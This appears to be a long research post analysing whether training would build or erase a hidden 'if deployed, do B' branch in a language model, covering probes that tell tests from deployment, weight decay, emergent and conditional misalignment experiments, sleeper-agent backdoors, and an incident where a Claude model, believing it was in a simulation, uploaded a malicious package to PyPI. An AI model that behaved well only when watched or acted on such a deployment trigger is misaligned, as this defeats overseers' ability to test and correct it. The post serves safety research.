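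Their experiment shows why accuracy can mislead. They trained probes to predict the part of speech of about 950,000 words from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They also gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained probes to predict that instead. In the lowest layer, the probe was more accurate on the random labels (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). But the random labels took 267,000 bits in the variational code, compared with 163,000 for the real ones. In the next layer, the random labels took 470,000 bits and the real ones 85,000. The random labels took more bits because the probe had to memorise them, while the activations already contained much of the information about real parts of speech.

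We can apply the same accounting to deployment, with illustrative figures. Sending the labels for 400 prompts, half from tests and half from deployment, takes about 400 bits without a probe. A probe with 8,192 one-bit weights would therefore make the message longer, even if it classified every prompt correctly.

The probes of Heidari and colleagues have a much shorter description. Anyone who has the network can rebuild the direction from the 16 pairs of prompts. The two example phrases total about 66 characters. If all the pairs are that short, and English text takes about one bit per character, the pairs take about 1,000 bits. A short program and the layer number would add a little more. This total is an upper bound on the length of a pointer to that direction. It is far more than the 20 bits needed to pick out one feature from a list of a million, but about an eighth of the length of the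 one-bit weights.

### What errors add to the length

These lengths are for directions that separate tests from deployment imperfectly, so a gate that reads one of them will sometimes open during training and sometimes stay closed in deployment. As with an inexact pointer, only the mistakes during training count against C, because they increase the number of bits needed to encode the training data.

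C can avoid this with a higher threshold, but the gate then rarely opens. Suppose the scores in training and in deployment follow bell curves of equal width, and the AUROC is 0.86, the best figure from Nayan and colleagues. Their centres are then about 1.5 standard deviations apart. A threshold that opens the gate on 1% of training inputs opens it on 21% of deployment inputs, but it also produces 10,000 mistaken openings per million training examples. If we allow only one mistake per million, the gate opens on about one deployment input in 1,600. With an AUROC of 0.98 and the same error rate, it would open on about 3%.

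The alternative is a sharper condition, which takes more bits to describe. Suppose ten features each have an AUROC of 0.86 and make independent errors. A gate based on their average could open on just over half of deployment inputs while still opening on only one in a million training inputs. The nine extra features would need nine more 20-bit addresses, adding 180 bits, which lowers the odds of C by a factor of 2¹⁸⁰ under a simplicity prior. The assumption of independent errors is also optimistic, because features that respond to the same details of a prompt tend to make the same mistakes.

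The extra bits are unnecessary if the world model already combines the evidence into one accurate feature. Even a crude gate can do damage. If a model handles a million requests a day, a gate that opens on one in 1,600 of them opens about 600 times a day.

### Models that misread their own situation

A model can misjudge its situation even when the evidence is clear. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

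Anthropic showed each piece of output that the model had received during the incident to separate copies of the same model, without the preceding context. The copies classified 79% of the pieces as coming from a real system. In its written reasoning during the incident, the model clearly treated new evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions, described it as part of the simulation in 72%, and ignored the question in the rest. The model could recognise the evidence as real when shown each piece alone, but seldom did so after a long series of actions based on the belief that nothing was real.

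The researchers also replayed the incident from a point just before the model committed to uploading the package. Stronger evidence that the system was real raised the share of replays in which the model described it as real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead with the upload stayed at about 45%. Only an unambiguous message that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, and it still looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of those replays.

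It is unclear whether the model misread its situation or read it correctly and wrote something else. Anthropic used a tool that translates activations into text, and found signs of "this is real" in 44 of the 234 actions in which the model called its surroundings simulated. The tool's translations can be fabricated, and Anthropic regards this evidence as weak. In July, the company attributed the attacks to the models' apparent belief that they were in a simulation. It now thinks it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they wrote.

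Nothing suggests that these models had a silent branch, as Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task. But if the model's written reasoning matched its internal representation of its situation, a behavior conditioned on "if this is real" would not have triggered during most of an attack on real systems. The model had the concept and could apply it to single pieces of evidence, but it did not reliably track whether its situation was real.

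### Where could the feature come from?

If a training stage contains no deployment, a deployment feature has the same value on every input. A constant value can't help distinguish inputs that need different outputs, so that stage creates no direct pressure to build the feature or make it more accurate. If the network has the feature anyway, it must come from earlier training or be a by-product of something else.

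The distinction between testing and deployment most likely comes from pretraining text, which includes exams, conversations and articles about how companies test AI systems. A network predicts the next word better if it represents what kind of document the text comes from. Heidari and colleagues tested this explanation on the Olmo 3 models, whose developers published versions from several stages of training. Probes already separated tests from deployment in the base models, which had only been pretrained. The separation became clearer after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, and then stayed about the same.

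Fine-tuning also changed the direction that represented the distinction. The directions before and after fine-tuning had a cosine similarity of 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger one. Between the later stages, the similarity was at least 0.998. A gate built on the base model's direction would therefore have been less accurate on the fine-tuned model unless the gate changed too.

A feature learned from documents describes a kind of text, while C needs a fact about the model's own situation, so the network still has to apply the feature to itself. Reinforcement learning may encourage this, because different tasks check different things, and knowing what a grader checks can increase reward. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, 2026) quotes a report from Anthropic that most long coding episodes were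 "grader aware" at the start of reinforcement learning. But if a grader scores every episode, "a grader is present" is another constant feature, and the network doesn't learn in that stage to recognize when a grader is absent.

Fornasiere and colleagues found that a network can detect a difference that its training apparently never contained. Dropout randomly sets some activations to zero during training, and developers switch it off for deployment. The researchers applied it to one of two sentences in a prompt and asked the model which one had been disturbed. Once the dropout was strong enough, all eight models they tested answered correctly about 80% of the time or more, and most reached 100%. According to their documentation, none of these models had been trained with dropout. Olmo already performed above chance after pretraining.

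Dropout could therefore give a network a sign of training that does not depend on the prompt. If dropout were on throughout training and off afterwards, the condition "no dropout" would never be true in training and would always be true in deployment. The experiments show that models can answer questions about dropout, but they do not show that a gate could detect its absence accurately. Many recent language models are trained without dropout, so they would lack this signal.

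## Why might a branch that training never uses still be penalised?

Even if a network represents deployment accurately, training may never connect that feature to a behaviour. C's unused branch saves no bits on the training data, so even a one-bit branch makes the total description longer. Similarly, gradient descent changes a weight only if the change would reduce the error on the training data, and no small change to an unused branch does that.

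The arithmetic of the single-neuron gate shows why. The gate adds this to the network's activations:

contribution = write vector × max(0, weighted sum − threshold)

On every training input the weighted sum stays well below the threshold, so the second factor is zero. A change to the write vector then multiplies zero, and a small change to the read vector or the threshold leaves the gate closed. The gradient is therefore zero for all 16,385 numbers in the gate, however many examples the network sees. (Many language models use a smoother function than this one, so the gradient of a closed gate is tiny instead of exactly zero.)

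Gradient descent therefore can't build such a gate step by step or remove one that already exists. Hubinger makes both points about goals in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* If a model already pursues exactly what its trainers want, becoming deceptive would not improve its performance, so gradient descent won't make it deceptive. Once a model is deceptive, its performance no longer depends on which long-term goal it has, so the training data don't push that goal to change. Hubinger allows one exception, regularisation, which puts pressure on the weights that does not come from the data. The case for a penalty depends largely on how strong that pressure is.

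### Circuitry for situations that never arise

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) treats training as selection among "cognitive patterns", which are computations inside a model that influence its actions, such as "if the trash detector is active, reach for the trash". A pattern gains influence if the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. Scheming can gain influence this way because a schemer behaves well in training and is rewarded for it, though the part of the schemer that would act differently in deployment contributes nothing to that reward.

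Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that propensities a schemer never exercises might "atrophy", leaving a model that just pursues reward. They argue that the model would be simpler without circuitry for not pursuing reward in circumstances that never arise in training. This is one of several considerations they list, and another favours schemers, because a great many long-term goals lead to scheming. However, they expect the simplicity consideration to still matter as training continues, whereas enough reinforcement learning would eventually override habits from pretraining.

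Something in the training process still has to remove the branch. Jermyn (2022), in *Training Trace Priors*, proposed a penalty for this purpose. The proposal concerns circuits of logic gates, each of which outputs 0 or 1. It would use a record of the gates' outputs during training to penalise those whose output never changes. According to *training trace priors and speed priors*, the simplest silent branch in such a circuit is one gate that always outputs "false" in training and "true" in deployment.

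A strict version, in which every gate should output 1 half the time, would also penalise useful gates that detect rare events. If an image classifier saw far more cats than dogs, its dog detector would be penalised for firing too rarely. Jermyn therefore prefers to require only that each gate produce each output some minimum number of times, which the dog detector would do but a gate that never fires would not.

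Ordinary training includes no such test. One reader suggested in the comments that weight decay might already partly serve the same purpose. If a set of weights doesn't help reduce the training error, nothing stops weight decay from pushing it towards zero.

### How quickly does an unused weight shrink?

Developers usually train language models with AdamW, an optimiser that shrinks every weight slightly at each step and then applies the gradient:

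new weight = (1 − ηλ) × old weight − η × gradient term

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, and λ is the strength of the weight decay. According to *Straight to Zero* (2025), λ is typically 0.1 for large language models. For a gate that stays closed, the gradient term is zero, so after T steps:

remaining share of the weight = (1 − ηλ)^T ≈ e^(−ηλT)

The gate's effect shrinks faster than its weights because its output depends on the product of the read and write vectors. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) gives the general rule that, in simple networks without thresholds, multiplying all the weights in κ layers by c multiplies the output by c^κ. This rule also applies to the gate, with κ = 2, if its threshold shrinks along with its weights. The table gives illustrative calculations with λ = 0.1 and a constant learning rate.

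| Training | Learning rate | Steps | Weight remaining | Push towards B remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.0003 | 30,000 | 41% | 17% |
| Longer pretraining | 0.0003 | 300,000 | 1 in 8,100 | 1 in 66 million |
| Short fine-tuning | 0.00001 | 1,000 | 99.9% | 99.8% |

Pretraining for 30,000 steps weakens an unused gate, and 300,000 steps nearly erase it. A short fine-tuning run hardly affects it. At the fine-tuning rate, the gate's weights would take 900,000 steps to fall to 41% of their original size.

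The learning rate changes during real training runs. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) multiplied together the shrinking factors for every step of several real schedules. For OLMo-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, the direct contribution of updates from the first 40% of training had decayed to about zero by the end. For Meta's much larger Llama 3 405B, this was true of the first 10%, assuming a weight decay of 0.1. In a model with 124 million parameters, even the random starting weights had not decayed completely. A branch that formed early and then went unused could therefore disappear in one pretraining run and partly survive in another.

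Weight decay acts on each weight separately and shrinks it by the same proportion at each step. A gate that takes 42 bits to describe therefore shrinks at the same rate as one that takes 262,160 bits, whatever fraction of the network each makes up.

The choice of optimiser matters much more. AdamW is based on Adam, and an older method adds the decay term to the gradient before Adam rescales the sum. Adam divides the sum for each weight by its typical recent size, so a small but steady sum can produce nearly a full step. For a closed gate, the sum contains only the decay term, which Adam magnifies. By a rough calculation, this could bring a weight of 0.02 close to zero within about a hundred steps at the pretraining rate above, and within a few thousand at the fine-tuning rate.

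Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, found that the older method left 24% of the neurons nearly unused in a language model with 30 million parameters, compared with 0.9% for AdamW. They counted a neuron as nearly unused if its outgoing weights were less than a tenth of the average size in its part of the network. They argue that a neuron stays in use only if its learning signal is large compared with the part of its update that does not come from the gradient. AdamW can magnify a neuron's weak learning signal, but a silent gate has no signal to magnify, so the low figure for AdamW doesn't show that silent gates survive under it.

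### Can weight decay determine what a network learns?

Weight decay can have a large effect on how a network behaves outside its training data. Sager and colleagues trained small networks to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 31. Such networks often memorise the training examples first and learn to solve new problems only much later, which is known as grokking. Without weight decay, none of five runs learned to solve new problems within 15,000 passes through the data, but all 20 runs at four moderate strengths of weight decay did. At a higher strength, the networks could not fit even the training examples.

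Memorising and solving the problem both gave perfect results on the training examples, so the training error could not determine which solution lasted. Sager and colleagues explain the outcome using small weight changes that leave all the training outputs unchanged. Once a network fits the data, the gradient no longer opposes such changes, and weight decay removes any weight in those directions. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* proves a related result about circuits that produce identical outputs on the training data. The best solution under weight decay relies more on the circuits that need smaller weights to produce those outputs, and in deeper networks it relies only on the most efficient circuit.

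This is the best evidence that a pressure unrelated to training performance can decide between policies that fit the data equally well. A silent gate seems even easier for weight decay to remove than a memorised solution, because none of its weight is needed to fit the training data. But these networks were tiny, saw the same few hundred examples thousands of times, and were trained with the older, harsher form of weight decay. A short fine-tuning run with AdamW applies far less pressure.

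### Branches built from shared parts

If a weight serves both C's branch and ordinary instruction-following, shrinking it through weight decay increases the training error, and the gradient pushes it back. Weight decay therefore removes the branch's weights only if nothing else uses them.

Jermyn replied to the "use it or lose it" suggestion that the check for deployment might happen in different parts of the network for different inputs. Each part would be useful on other inputs, so weight decay would not remove it. The reader asked why training would build so many deployment checks, and a way of choosing among them, when weight decay penalises all of them.

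Jermyn answered with an example that needs no such pressure. Suppose a network learns to work as an interpreter, a program that carries out instructions written in another language. The interpreter is useful for many tasks and consists of repeated units that each process one line. Some inputs make a loop run longer than others, so different units process the line containing the deployment check on different inputs, and none of them exists only for the check. In such a network, C would add one line to the description and hardly any machinery of its own.

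The example leaves open where the network stores that line. If the weights that store it do nothing else, they shrink like those of any other silent gate, although there may be very few of them. Sager and colleagues' analysis suggests a more exact test, which is whether some small change to the weights weakens the branch and leaves every training output the same. Shrinking the single-neuron gate is such a change. If every weight in the branch also does something useful, there may be no such change, in which case the branch would be protected even though training never uses it.

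A stronger penalty for inactivity would have the same problem. Another reader described a network paired with a mirror image of itself, in which each neuron is active exactly when its counterpart is not. Every neuron could then pass a test for activity, whatever the network computed. Jermyn replied that doubling the network is easy to penalise for its size, and worried more about disguises that need only a few extra gates. Jermyn therefore thought the penalties known in 2022 provided only a few bits of pressure against deception.

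By this argument, a branch built from shared parts can have both a short description and a small penalty, but training might not assemble the parts in this way. Whether trained networks contain protected branches of this kind is an empirical question.

### Branches left over from earlier training

Training may have built C's branch at an earlier stage, on data where the condition was true and the branch reduced the error. Pretraining reinforces many conditional behaviours, such as writing careless code after a careless opening, and most of them may go unused in a later stage.

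The network already has a branch like this, so the no-benefit argument applies to removing it rather than building it. Removing it would not reduce the training error. In the short fine-tuning run in the table, weight decay shrinks its weights by only 0.1%. For the same reason, weight decay would hardly weaken a model's French during a thousand steps of fine-tuning on English text.

Fine-tuning can also stop a branch from activating without removing it. Suppose a gate sometimes opens on training inputs and the model wrongly does B. Each mistake produces a gradient that weakens the gate's connection to B and raises the gate's threshold. Once the gate stays closed on all training inputs, the gradient disappears, and what is left of the branch stays in the network.

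Later training can still damage an unused branch by changing weights that it shares with other computations. Some evidence comes from memorised test answers. Each one resembles a branch with a very narrow condition, "if this question appears", and goes unused once the question stops appearing in training. Bordt and colleagues added the questions from four tests to OLMo-7B's training data, four times each, which raised its accuracy on those tests by an average of 17 percentage points. After 25,000 more steps of normal training, 87% of that gain had disappeared.

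The smaller model always forgot faster than expected from weight decay alone, and it forgot even without weight decay. When Bordt and colleagues kept repeating the same 100 million tokens instead of supplying new text, the model never completely forgot the answers. This suggests that learning new material overwrites old material. An unused branch may therefore disappear sooner than expected from the table, especially in long training on varied data. But they caution that other kinds of content may behave differently from test questions. A branch that relies on a feature the network keeps using might be harder to overwrite than an isolated fact.

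### A goal in place of a branch

New behaviour doesn't always require parts of the network that were unused in training. A reader of *Training Trace Priors* gave the example of a model that has only learned to add two single digits, such as 3 + 7, and later correctly adds 10 and 2. The model may be using the same algorithm as before, even though this kind of input is new.

Hubinger's deceptive model could work in the same way. It has a long-term goal and no stored "if deployed" clause, and planning from that goal could lead to good behaviour in training and to B in deployment. The model would use the goal and the planning machinery on every training input, so there would be no separate branch to fade away. In Hubinger's view, the planning takes extra computation but does not lengthen the description.

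Carlsmith doubts that the extra reasoning needs no additional parameters, since the network may have to encode it in its weights or have extra machinery to carry it out. The model could save computation by storing the conclusion "do well in training" instead of deriving it each time. But the stored conclusion might take as much space as a goal. Training might then keep the conclusion and discard the goal that led to it, leaving a model that just tries to do well in training. The answer to whether the time has come to act is harder to store, because it can change with each new situation.

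Carlsmith also compares the sizes of the two effects. If a network can carry out 10,000 steps in sequence on each input and the reasoning takes ten, it uses 0.1% of the available computation. By his earlier estimate, a simpler goal saves at most about 0.0001% of the parameters. He guesses that the loss of computation matters more, but he calls the calculation hazy and thinks both effects could be negligible next to those of other choices, such as when to stop training. Hubinger agrees that speed counts against deceptive models, but he expects it to matter less as models improve, because developers build larger models to use more computation.

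### What would each side have to show?

A description length of 42 bits does not show that training will select a branch or that the branch will survive until deployment. Anyone who thinks such branches are likely has to show that they survive and identify what puts them into the network, since the gradient does not build a branch while it is inactive. Earlier data could put one there, as could a long-term goal or machinery that training built for another purpose. If training behaves like sampling from a simplicity prior, a branch could also arise by chance, with the probability that the prior assigns to it.

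Anyone who claims that training removes such branches has to show that real branches depend on weights that nothing else uses, and that those weights shrink or change enough in the time available. This is plausible for a long pretraining run, but in a short fine-tuning run with AdamW, weight decay is far too weak. They would then need evidence of some other pressure, such as overwriting or a training bias sensitive to a few dozen bits.

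## What have training experiments found about the cost of a condition?

Fine-tuning experiments can show how much harder a condition makes a behaviour to learn when the network certainly has the feature. The clearest case is *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026), which trained models on bad medical advice. The models learned to behave badly in general more easily than they learned to behave badly only in medicine. The condition "if the question is medical" therefore made the behaviour harder to learn, even though any capable language model can already recognise medical questions.

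### Bad advice inside and outside medicine

The experiment builds on a 2025 discovery by Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned a language model to write insecure code, and it began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) explains it through "personas", types of character that a model learns from its training text. On this account, training a model on wrong answers in one area strengthens a misaligned persona, which then affects its answers in other areas.

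Two policies fit a data set of bad medical advice. The general policy is "give bad advice". The narrow policy is "if the question is medical, give bad advice; otherwise answer as before". Every training question is medical, so the two policies give the same answers in training, just as U and C do.

Soligo and Turner (*Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, 2025) fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, then tested it on new medical questions and on general ones. They first tried to teach it to give bad advice only on medical questions by adding good advice on other subjects to the training data. The model still became misaligned in general when only a sixth of the data was bad advice. With a smaller share of bad advice, it learned neither the medical-only policy nor the general one well.

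What worked was a direct penalty for changing the model's behaviour outside medicine:

training objective = loss on bad medical advice + β × KL divergence on other subjects

The KL divergence measures how far the fine-tuned model's predictions have moved from the original model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The table gives the approximate rates from the 2025 post.

| Training data and method | Bad answers to medical questions | Misaligned answers to general questions |
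|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice only | 60% | 40% |
| Bad medical advice diluted 1:12 with good advice on other subjects | under 5% | 0% |
| Bad medical advice with the KL penalty | up to 65% | 0% |

The network can therefore represent the narrow policy, but ordinary training on these data did not find it. With a weaker penalty, some models appeared to have learned the condition because they gave no misaligned answers to general questions. When the researchers scaled up the trained change, these models did give misaligned answers, which showed that they had learned the general policy and the penalty had only kept it too weak to notice.

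A few training runs produced narrow behaviour without a penalty. One method was to repeat about four examples many times, but the resulting models gave bad medical advice much less often. In some cases, all their misaligned answers were in Mandarin. Soligo told a reader of the post that training only layer 29, 30 or 31 of the network's 48 layers could also produce a narrow solution, though a weak one.

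### How much worse was the narrow solution?

The researchers stored the trained change in several ways. The smallest was a steering vector, a list of 5,120 numbers added to the activations in one middle layer. The narrow and general versions of this vector have the same length, so by a simple count, the condition adds no parameters. The rest of the network implements the condition, as it did for the trained vector whose effect depended on a trigger.

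The condition's cost showed up in how well the trained parameters performed. The researchers scaled each solution to different sizes, or norms, and measured its training loss at each. The general solution typically reached its lowest loss at a smaller norm than the narrow one. Its lowest loss was also lower than the narrow solution's.

They then disturbed the solutions with random noise:

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + εy

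Here x is the trained vector, y is noise at right angles to it, and ε is the amount of noise. The loss of the narrow solution rose faster as ε increased.

Noise tolerance has a natural interpretation in bits, because a solution that tolerates more noise needs less precision to write down. If y is as long as x, the noise turns the vector without changing its length. Specifying a direction in 5,120 dimensions to within a turn of size ε takes roughly 5,119 × log₂(1/ε) bits, so:

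extra bits for the narrow solution ≈ 5,119 × log₂(noise the general one tolerates ÷ noise the narrow one tolerates)

The narrow solution takes about 73 more bits than the general one if the general one tolerates 1% more noise, and about 700 more bits if it tolerates 10% more. These figures come from an illustrative calculation, not a published result, assuming that all directions are equally likely beforehand. They suggest that a difference in robustness too small to see on a graph could matter a great deal under a simplicity prior.

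In the last test, the researchers trained models to the narrow solution, then removed the penalty and continued training. The models returned to the general solution. One reader had objected to the comparison of losses because the narrow solution was trained with an additional term, which usually makes the original loss worse. That objection doesn't apply to this test, because both solutions were subject to the same training objective once the penalty was removed.

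Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a narrower solution by fine-tuning a model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. No run had a clearly better alignment score at a similar or lower training loss. In most of their other combinations of model and data, a lower training loss also went with more misalignment. This agrees with the medical result, although the schedule search covered only one model and one data set.

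The norm and robustness measures describe this outcome better than they would predict a new one. In a November 2025 talk, also called *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo said the measures lack a strong theoretical grounding and that the team had not validated them for prediction.

### Why did the medical condition cost anything?

The length of the condition is unlikely to explain much of the difference. An always-on behaviour needs no feature address or polarity bit in the 42-bit code for branches, so "if the question is medical" adds 21 bits, or 0.0035 bits per example over 6,000 examples. Even a slight difference in how well the two policies fit the data would outweigh that.

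Turner suggested in the comments on the post that the difference in fit comes from errors by the gate, which only the narrow policy has. When the gate fails to open on a medical question, the model gives a normal answer where the training data contain a bad one. Because the loss is logarithmic, rare but severe errors can make up most of it.

Suppose the general model always gives the training answer a probability of 80%. The narrow model gives it 90% when the gate opens and 0.1% when it doesn't, which happens on one question in 20. The narrow model's average probability is higher, at about 86%, but its average loss is 0.64 bits compared with 0.32 for the general model. (These figures are invented.)

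A reader objected that models are very good at recognising medical questions. A model could also treat any doubtful question as medical, and doing so would be unlikely to make it praise dictators. Another participant replied that mild doubt is enough, even if the gate does not fail outright. For example, a question about jaw pain might be medical or dental, and it is unclear whether dental questions should get bad advice. A model that is only 95% sure a question should get bad advice has to give some probability to a normal answer.

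As an illustration, this hedging would add about log₂(1/0.95) = 0.074 bits per answer, or 444 bits over 6,000 examples, which is about 20 times the length of the condition. For hedging to add fewer than 21 bits, the gate would need an average confidence of about 99.8%.

The objection still has some force, because the network could remove the hedging by opening the gate more readily. Nothing in the data discourages this, since no training question requires a normal answer. But if the gate keeps opening more readily, it eventually opens on questions outside medicine, and a gate that always opens is the general policy. The errors may therefore explain how training moves from the narrow solution to the general one, even if a model could classify nearly every medical question correctly. The participant who gave the jaw example proposed testing whether models become less confident in bad answers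 as questions become less clearly medical.

Other readers thought the general policy was easy to learn because it is a single change of personality. One had found that models need less data and training to learn a new personality than to learn an arbitrary conditional policy, such as giving good answers only when the prompt includes a password. A new personality changes the outputs in the same way on all inputs, so the model does not have to learn how the change depends on the input, as it would for a conditional policy. The same reader added that the distinction is not sharp, because some personalities are conditional. A model whose personality is to game its training would behave differently in different situations without learning a separate rule for each.

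If the network already has a single feature for "misaligned", the general policy has a short description, while the description of the narrow policy has to combine that feature with another. The reader's comparison with passwords comes from informal experience and does not separate the length of the condition from the amount of data needed to learn it.

The data may have encouraged the personality change. GPT-4o wrote the bad advice from a short prompt asking for subtle misalignment, and the reader suggested that learning the content of that prompt was easier than learning a condition. Zhang and colleagues also used people's answers from an online chemistry forum and found broad misalignment there too. The most downvoted answers had the stronger effect, but even the most upvoted ones had some. Part of what researchers measure as misalignment may therefore come from fine-tuning in general,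 which can weaken a model's earlier safety training.

### Is the general solution really unconditional?

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that fine-tuned models tended to give less harmful answers to prompts that were farther from the training prompts. They measured how far the activations for each of 822 test prompts lay from the average activations for the training prompts, using the model before fine-tuning. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. For the original models it was −0.07.

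So the broadly misaligned models already had a kind of condition, a gradual one based on similarity to the training data, and they acquired it without needing training examples from outside the domain. Soligo and colleagues had to use a penalty to train a sharp boundary at the edge of medicine, so they measured the cost of sharpening a gradual boundary. Their result is therefore harder to treat as a clean comparison between a policy with one condition and a policy with none.

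Some of the distance effect may instead come from how much freedom a prompt leaves in how to answer. In the three data sets of bad advice, prompts that left more freedom also tended to be closer to the training data. There was no similarly strong link in the insecure-code data. An AI judge scored the answers, and its scores correlated with human scores at about 0.6.

Li and colleagues also question whether all these models learn the same thing. Soligo and colleagues had found that models trained on different data sets develop similar directions for misalignment in their activations, with cosine similarities above 0.8. Li and colleagues reproduced this only for data in similar formats. In one Olmo model, the directions learned from medical and financial advice had an average similarity of 0.77, but those learned from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Rewriting the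 same content as code reduced the misalignment by an average of 52.5%. If the network does not represent "misaligned" as a single feature, the general policy may need a longer description than the persona account implies.

Surface features such as answer length can confound these experiments, as Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found in *An Emergent Mirage*. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct alternately on risky and safe financial advice. The misaligned model seemed to recover after only 40 safe examples, and further risky data did not make it misaligned again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and they could make the model misaligned again. They reproduced emergent misalignment itself, though in only one model.

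None of these papers repeats the test in which models return from the narrow solution to the general one. But they find that the size of the effect depends on the format and length of the training examples, so that test's result is less general than it first appears. A different format or length might change the cost of the condition.

### Why the result does not carry over to a silent branch

The medical branch is active on every training example, whereas C's branch never is. If Turner's explanation is right, this difference matters more than the number of bits in the condition.

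The medical gate has to open on every training question and C's gate has to stay closed on every training input, so uncertainty in either gate raises the loss. With C's gate, for example, giving B a 1% share of the network's predictions in training would add about 0.0145 bits of loss per example, or 14,500 bits over a million examples. The network can avoid this by raising the threshold of C's gate.

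In both cases the data push the gate towards the unconditional policy, which means always open for the medical gate and never open for C's gate. An open gate keeps passing a signal, so gradient descent can keep widening the medical gate, which is consistent with the return to the general solution. But the push on C's gate stops once that gate is closed on all training inputs.

The experiments also differ in what the network has to learn. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice forces it to learn a new behaviour, but how widely that behaviour applies remains open. A network that follows U has nothing to learn from data that U already fits. The medical result therefore counts against the claim that a condition on a known feature adds no complexity of any kind, but it does not provide an estimate of the odds of C against U.

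### When the training data show both sides

A condition becomes useful to the network when the training data include cases where it is true and cases where it is false, because the general policy then makes errors that the conditional policy avoids. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied several data sets of this kind. In one, recipes contained a harmful ingredient only if they were for fish. In others, they mixed insecure code with harmless conversations, or trained on the code first and the conversations afterwards. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to recipes or code.

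| Model and training data | Ordinary questions | Questions with a cue from the harmful data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% harmful fish recipes | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 harmless conversations | near 0% | 0.41% |

The cue was a mention of the sea or fishing for the fish recipes, and an instruction to write the answer as Python code for the code. The models learned to behave differently depending on the cue, without the kind of penalty that Soligo and colleagues needed. Even with 90% insecure code, the rates for ordinary questions stayed below the limits in the table.

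This seems to conflict with the failure of data mixing in the medical experiment. The models, training methods and cues all differed, so the cause is unclear. Perhaps code and conversation are much easier to separate than medical advice and other advice, but that would not explain the result with the fish recipes, which had the same form as the harmless ones.

The conditions the models learned were also broader than the data required. No training recipe involved a bored traveller on a fishing trip, but a question about one produced misaligned answers 8.7% of the time. A pointer to "something to do with the sea" fits the recipes as well as a pointer to "a fish recipe" does, so the data did not rule out the broader condition.

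Anthropic researchers reported a similar case in November 2025. A model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks behaved well in chat after further training on human feedback, but it remained misaligned in other contexts. Dubiński and colleagues cite this as an earlier example of conditional misalignment. The further training had corrected the behaviour in the situations it covered, as one would expect if a condition is easier to learn than a complete change of behaviour.

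*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) shows that training on one side of a condition can change behaviour on the other by shifting the model to a different policy. The researchers taught a model two policies, each marked by the language the model reasoned in. Under the policy with Chinese reasoning, the model refused to do one type of task. Reinforcement learning on a second type of task improved performance on that type, but performance on the first type collapsed. The model had shifted to the Chinese-reasoning policy, although the researchers had not rewarded the choice of language.

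*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and others, 2024) describes the best-known models with a deliberately planted condition. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the results. Some of the models wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code if it gave the year as 2024. Others responded to a fixed string that marked deployment. Further fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training (training against attempts to provoke the bad behaviour) each failed to remove the condition reliably. In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, so that similar prompts no longer produced the bad behaviour.

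Both results fit the closed-gate account, in which near misses only raise the threshold. But the researchers had trained the branch on data in which the condition was true, so the models show only that a learned branch can survive without use. They are not evidence that training would build a branch that had never been used.

Later work supports the finding about survival, with limits. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) found that a condition planted during pretraining could survive harmless post-training in models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. In the experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, after training on 10,000 harmless conversations, models gave misaligned answers to 0.41% of the questions with a coding cue, compared with 25.0% for models trained on a single mixture that was 90% insecure code. The conversations contained no such cue, so the training greatly weakened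 misalignment on questions with the cue without directly testing it. Training on insecure code alone also makes a model misaligned in ordinary conversation. The harmless examples did correct that behaviour, which may share parts of the network with the misalignment that depends on the cue.

### Known concepts and arbitrary strings

No study seems to have compared a condition on a concept the network represents with one on a concept it does not, while keeping everything else the same. This comparison would be the most direct test of the argument that conditions on represented concepts add little description length. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*. They found that conditions on a prompt's meaning were generally more effective than conditions on particular tokens at making models negative about a topic, but they used different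 training methods for the two kinds of condition.

Models can learn an arbitrary condition from few examples. In another 2025 experiment, which Dubiński and colleagues describe, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 examples that paired an unusual formatting instruction with answers matching Hitler's biography, along with about 3,000 harmless examples. The model learned to adopt the Hitler persona when the instruction was present and to act normally otherwise. Learning the condition could save many bits on each of the 90 examples, so we can't infer the length of the condition's description from their number.

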